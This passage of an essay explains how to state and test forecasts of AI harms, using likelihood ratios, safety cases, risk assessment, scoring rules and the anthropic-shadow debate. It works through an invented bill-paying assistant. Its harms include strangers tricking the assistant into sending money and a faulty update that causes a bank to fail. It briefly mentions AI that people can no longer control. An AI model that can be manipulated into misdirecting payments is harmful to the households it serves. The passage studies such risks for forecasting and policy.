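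The professionals whom Vicens interviewed were more accurate than the article's opening line. They said that existing AI could already find plenty of flaws and that fixing them was the hard part, and the race to patch PHP and the backlog of unfixed flaws both support this view. But if they meant more than the next few weeks, they worried too little about how soon attackers would benefit. Marcus's argument from two quiet months was weak when he made it. Even a calm October would not have made it decisive, since seven quiet months would still have left the example's believer at 40%.

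Investigators could say more about Mythos and its rivals if they knew which models the attackers had used. So far, published reports name the model in 119 of the 289 attacks listed in *AI Hacking Incidents*.

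## Stating a forecast so that early outcomes can test it

When Anthropic warned about hacking and OpenAI warned about GPT-2, neither said what observers should see by a given date if the warning was right, so both sides could cite the same uneventful months as evidence for their view. A developer can prevent much of this argument by writing down such predictions in a page or two before the release.

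### What to write down before the release

For each harm, the forecast should give:

- a description exact enough for a stranger to decide whether the harm has happened
- the rate per unit of use if the warning is true and if it is false, with the planned precautions in place
- the exposure expected by certain dates
- the latency
- how people would notice the harm and trace it to the product, and how often they would succeed
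- the number of visible harms to expect by each date, if the warning is true and if it is false
- the prior probability that the warning is true.

Forecasters often leave out the rate of early incidents they would expect if the warning were false. Sceptics then have to supply it, because a likelihood ratio compares that rate with the one expected if the warning is true. Somebody outside the company should decide which events count as incidents.

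*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related document, the safety case, which developers in aviation and nuclear power already write. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below 1 in 10 million per year. The argument expires once the model has improved by more than the developer allowed for, and the developer then has to write a new one.

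Forecasts of harm should expire in the same way, because a rate estimated for one version may not fit the next. A period without harm could not test the numerical limit, because by the rule of three it would have to last 30 million years. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics think they give false assurance.

AI companies' published safety frameworks are usually less specific. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that many of them rely on "if-then commitments", in which the company promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, these frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Outsiders may be able to check whether a company kept such a promise, but they can't work out how much harm the company expected.

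### An invented release

Suppose a company is about to release an AI assistant that pays households' bills and manages their insurance. On the first day 200,000 households sign up, and all keep using it. An employee has warned of three harms, and sceptical colleagues think each is much less common than the employee does.

- **Theft:** strangers trick the assistant into sending them more than $1,000. The employee expects one theft per 20,000 households a year, and the sceptics expect one per 120,000. Victims notice within days, and investigators trace 60% of the thefts to the assistant.
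- **Lapsed insurance:** the assistant cancels a policy that the household needs. The employee expects one case per 1,000 households a year, and the sceptics expect one per 10,000. A household finds out only when it makes a claim, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and half of these households realise that the assistant was responsible.
- **Bank failure:** a faulty update makes most of the assistants send the same wrong payment at once, and a bank collapses. The employee expects this once in 25 years, and the sceptics expect it once in 500. Nobody could miss it.

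| Harm | Visible cases after 1 year, if the employee is right | If the sceptics are right | After 5 years, if the employee is right | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 6 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Lapsed insurance | 0.5 | 0.05 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| Bank failure | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The insurance figures grow 25-fold in five years because the number of lapsed policies and the time each household has gone without cover both grow fivefold. When harm builds up like this, a benign first year is an especially poor guide to later years.

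After a year there have been two thefts, no complaints about insurance and no bank failure. For the thefts, we need a likelihood ratio that also works when some harm has appeared. If the warning implies m₁ visible harms, the rival view implies m₀, and observers see k, the ratio is

(m₁ / m₀)^k × e^(−(m₁ − m₀))

Each harm that appears multiplies the odds by m₁ / m₀, and the last term accounts for the harms that did not appear. With two thefts, the full multiplier is 6² × e^(−5), or 0.24, so an observer who had given the theft warning a 40% chance should lower it to 14%. The same observer's belief in the insurance warning should fall from 40% to 30%, and in the bank warning from 10% to 9.7%.

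The two thefts are evidence against the employee's figure, which implied six, although a newspaper might report them as proof that the employee was right. If only 50,000 households had signed up, the employee would have expected 1.5 thefts and the other side 0.25. The same two thefts would then have favoured the employee by about 10 to 1 and raised the probability that the employee was right from 40% to 87%. The forecast therefore has to give rates as well as totals, so that people can recalculate the totals when adoption differs from the plan.

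Instead of waiting for insurance claims, the company could check the policies of 5,000 households at the end of the year. It should expect to find about five wrongly cancelled if the employee is right, or 0.5 if the sceptics are. If it finds four, belief in the insurance warning rises from 30% to 98%, even though no customer has complained. The company could have planned this check before the release, because the written forecast describes a harm that is common but takes years to notice.

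### Whether anyone could refute such a warning

Like the warnings about biological attacks, the bank warning is hard to refute by waiting. It would take about 79 years without a failure to provide 20-to-1 evidence against the warning. The employee can make it easier to test by also forecasting the steps that lead to the disaster.

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight do this with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the ways a system could fail and estimate how likely each is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues extend the method to AI, where records of past failures are scarce, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They ask assessors to place each risk in a broad probability band, such as one spanning a factor of ten, rather than give an exact probability, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind the estimate.

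In the invented release, the two sides might break the bank failure down like this:

- A faulty update makes many assistants send the same wrong payment. The employee expects this twice a year, and the sceptics expect it once in ten years.
- The fault reaches most households before anyone stops it. Both sides put this at 1 in 10.
- The bank then collapses. Both sides put this at 1 in 5.

Multiplying the steps gives the employee's forecast of once in 25 years and the sceptics' forecast of once in 500. The two sides disagree only about how often faulty updates happen, and the company's logs would record every one. The probability of a year without any is e^(−2) if the employee is right and e^(−0.1) if the sceptics are, so the likelihood ratio is 0.15. Belief in the bank warning then falls from 10% to 1.6%, instead of to 9.7%.

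If each of the method's three estimates could be ten times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. Wisakanto and colleagues add that engineers can't divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid, and that a model may fail in a way nobody listed. Seeing none of the listed failures is therefore weak evidence that unlisted ones won't occur.

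Some people who warn of disaster can't say how often it will happen, when it will happen, or what would happen first. They may still have a good general argument, but they can't expect credit for their warning when something bad eventually happens. Sceptics who call a warning hype should likewise say how much harm would change their minds.

### Which changes of belief are irrational

Suppose the company had kept no logs, so that the only evidence about the bank warning was that no bank had failed. A 10% belief should then fall to about 7% after ten quiet years and 4% after 25. A forecaster still at 10% needs to point to new evidence that offset those quiet years. Otherwise they have violated conservation of expected evidence.

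A predictable fall of this kind is rational, and an estimate can also drift upwards for good reasons. Suppose regulators have an 80% chance of approving the assistant, and an approved assistant has a 5% chance of ever causing a bank failure. The overall chance of a failure is 4%. It will probably rise to 5%, because the regulators will probably approve the assistant, but it will fall to zero if they refuse. Approval cannot justify a larger rise. If someone thought approval was 80% likely and moves from 4% to 30% when it happens, either their earlier estimate was far too low or their new one is far too high.

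Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will ever become x times as large. If the chance were greater, the average of their possible future estimates would be higher than their present one, even if all the others were zero. For example, suppose someone gives an AI disaster a 1% chance but thinks there is a 30% chance that next year's models will raise their estimate to 10%. The average of their possible future estimates is at least 3%, so their present estimate should be at least 3% too.

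People break this rule when they expect a much better model, see one that is as good as they expected, and become far more worried. They already had the information but had not taken it seriously until they saw the model. The rule also applies to people who are almost certain of disaster. Someone who puts the probability of disaster at 99% should think there is at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 90%.

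Frequent swings in an estimate are another bad sign. If a person's beliefs are consistent, the chance that their estimate will go from 10% to 20% and back five times is less than 2%. Someone whose estimate does this every few weeks is probably responding to their mood rather than to evidence.

A forecaster who realises that an old estimate was careless should say so and replace it at once, rather than adjust it gradually to look consistent. If they have to do this often, other people should give less weight to their next estimate.

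### Scoring the forecaster

Two common scoring rules measure a forecaster's record, and a lower score is better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Score | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 0.1% |
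|---|---|---|
| Brier, no event | 0.0004 | 0.000001 |
| Brier, event | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Logarithmic, no event | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic, event | 3.9 | 6.9 |

Suppose one forecaster gives a harmful event a 2% chance and another gives it a 0.1% chance. Although the forecasts differ twentyfold, one uneventful outcome favours the lower one by only 1.02 to 1. If each forecaster repeats their forecast for many independent cases, it takes 156 uneventful outcomes to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. If four events happen in 200 cases, the record favours the 2% forecast by about 3,700 to 1.

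Even then, the average Brier scores would be nearly equal, at 0.0196 and 0.0200. The average logarithmic scores would differ more clearly, at 0.098 and 0.139, so the logarithmic rule is better for rare events. It is also harsh, because a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinitely bad score if it happens.

Pooling works only if the forecasts are largely independent. Two hundred forecasts that all depend on whether one AI model is dangerous provide little more evidence than one. Few people who warn of disasters have made hundreds of separate forecasts, so scoring their predictions of more common events is more practical.

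In the invented release, the employee overestimated theft and faulty updates but was right about insurance. The likelihood ratios for all the evidence multiply to only 2.6 to 1 in favour of the employee's figures over the sceptics'. On this record, neither side deserves much more trust than the other, even though the employee found a serious problem that the sceptics had dismissed.

### The charge of crying wolf

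At a conference in December 2024, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem" among people who warn about AI. He said others were starting to discount their predictions because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". At the same event, investor Sarah Guo argued that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world too.

Guo's history only weakly supports the charge. Some Victorian doctors thought rail travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires after several people had died. These were fears of limited harm, and the fear of the wires was reasonable. These examples show that people can be wrong about new technology, but not how often experts are wrong when they warn of a global disaster.

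People accused of crying wolf also reply that asking for precautions is different from predicting a disaster. If a harm would be 100 times as bad as the burden of preventing it, precautions are worth taking whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance at 2% each time is therefore right to raise the alarm, even though on average 49 out of 50 alarms will be followed by no harm. The boy in the fable, by contrast, said there was a wolf when he knew there wasn't.

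Some warnings are also too recent to have failed. In 2023, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong until 2043.

The critics still have a point. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed that developers pause or withdraw certain large models unless they could prove them trustworthy. Its lower size limit was low enough to cover models already in public use. People who remember this may reasonably trust the next proposed limit less, even though the proposal wasn't a failed prediction. And if few specific predictions by those who warn about AI have failed, that may be because they have made few specific predictions at all.

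False alarms do harm even when the forecaster reasons well, because listeners who have heard 49 of them may ignore the next warning. A forecaster can reduce that harm by giving the probability with each warning and by announcing when a warning has expired. Listeners can then check whether about one in fifty of the warnings given a 2% probability comes true.

### Harms that would leave nobody to observe them

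Some disasters would kill everyone who might have recorded them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record makes such disasters look rarer than they are, because no one can find a fatal one in their own past. ("Anthropic" here refers to the existence of observers, not to the company.)

In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a huge volcanic eruption has a probability P of happening in a given period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. For people alive afterwards, the probability that there was an eruption in their past is

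PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/11. The paper concludes that people who relied on their own history would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so the paper holds that history should give us no confidence in estimates for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. Evidence that depends less on our survival, such as a telescope survey of asteroids, would avoid the problem.

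Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence like any other, and that the argument leaves it out. Suppose a world has lasted eleven periods and had one eruption. We can compare the theory that P is 1/2 with the theory that it is 1/11, keeping Q at 0.1:

- Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if P is 1/11.
- Among worlds that survive, having exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if P is 1/2.
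- The whole record, survival and one eruption together, is therefore about 72 times as likely if P is 1/11.

According to Thomas, the shadow argument uses the number of eruptions but leaves out the much stronger evidence from survival. When people use both, their best estimate is close to the rate they observed.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can object that survivors were bound to find that they had survived. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who watches Earth and would have lived through any eruption there. She can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same history has only one extra piece of information, "I am the human", which has no bearing on volcanoes, so the human can draw the same conclusion.

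Selection matters in some cases. A researcher who seeks out centenarians learns little about their diet from their long lives, because the search would have found only centenarians whatever their diet. If the researcher had chosen the same people in childhood, their long lives would be good evidence about their diet.

Thomas's argument relies on a disputed view about how probabilities should depend on the number of observers, and he expects disagreement about it. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, also concludes that the simple method is probably sound, though its author worries about missing something that many clever people have seen. Thomas has the better case, because evidence is no weaker when people could not have seen different evidence.

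The dispute matters a great deal for natural disasters. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years. Taken at face value, that record is about a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is 1 in 100 million per year than if it is 7 in 100,000 per year.

Whether to discount survival as evidence hardly matters for a new technology, because a few years of survival are weak evidence even when counted in full. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a technology carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction should still put that chance at 29.4% after three years of survival.

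A forecast of human extinction can be scored only if people survive, so the scores always favor the forecaster who gave extinction the lowest probability. We should therefore judge forecasters of extinction on the earlier steps they predict, such as what AI systems will be able to do and how safeguards will fail.

### Acting on a small probability

People can agree on how likely a harm is and still disagree about what to do. Suppose the bank failure would cost $2 billion. Before the release, a 10% belief in the employee's warning implies a yearly chance of

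0.10 × 1/25 + 0.90 × 1/500 = 0.58%

The expected loss is then $11.6 million a year. Capping the total that the assistants can pay out in an hour would halve the risk, saving an expected $5.8 million a year. If the cap costs customers $4 million in delayed payments, the company should adopt it, even though the warning is probably false.

A year without a bank failure lowers the cap's value only to $5.7 million, so the company should keep the cap, but a year without a faulty update lowers its value to $2.6 million, so the company should drop it. The cap doesn't prevent faulty updates, so it can't be the reason there were none.

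Governments face a harder version of this choice with AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "evidence dilemma". The full statement, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), is that measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it too late to act if AI suddenly becomes much more capable. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

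The dilemma is most severe for loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that once the danger is clear, there might not be enough time left to do the technical work needed to prevent it. It also tells policymakers to consider the cost of preparing and the possibility that the risk may never materialise.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but argues against waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. It addresses some risks now and defers others until there is more evidence about the AI abilities they would require. Deferral is reasonable if AI improves gradually, as the paper expects, but a sudden jump in ability could cause a deferred harm before anyone had prepared for it.

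The choice is easier when a government can act in ways that also produce evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends policies that improve scientific understanding, and Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals of this kind. They find that the United States, China, the European Union and four other countries could all do substantially more toward these goals.

How long to wait also depends on how soon better evidence will arrive. The insurance check in the invented release would take a few weeks, so the company could reasonably finish it before redesigning the product. A government that waited for a biological attack before deciding whether AI makes one more likely might wait for decades. When evidence will be slow to arrive and the harm would be severe, it makes sense to start with precautions that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, and to write down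 in advance which results would end them. The company could state before the release that it will remove the payment cap after one year without a faulty update.
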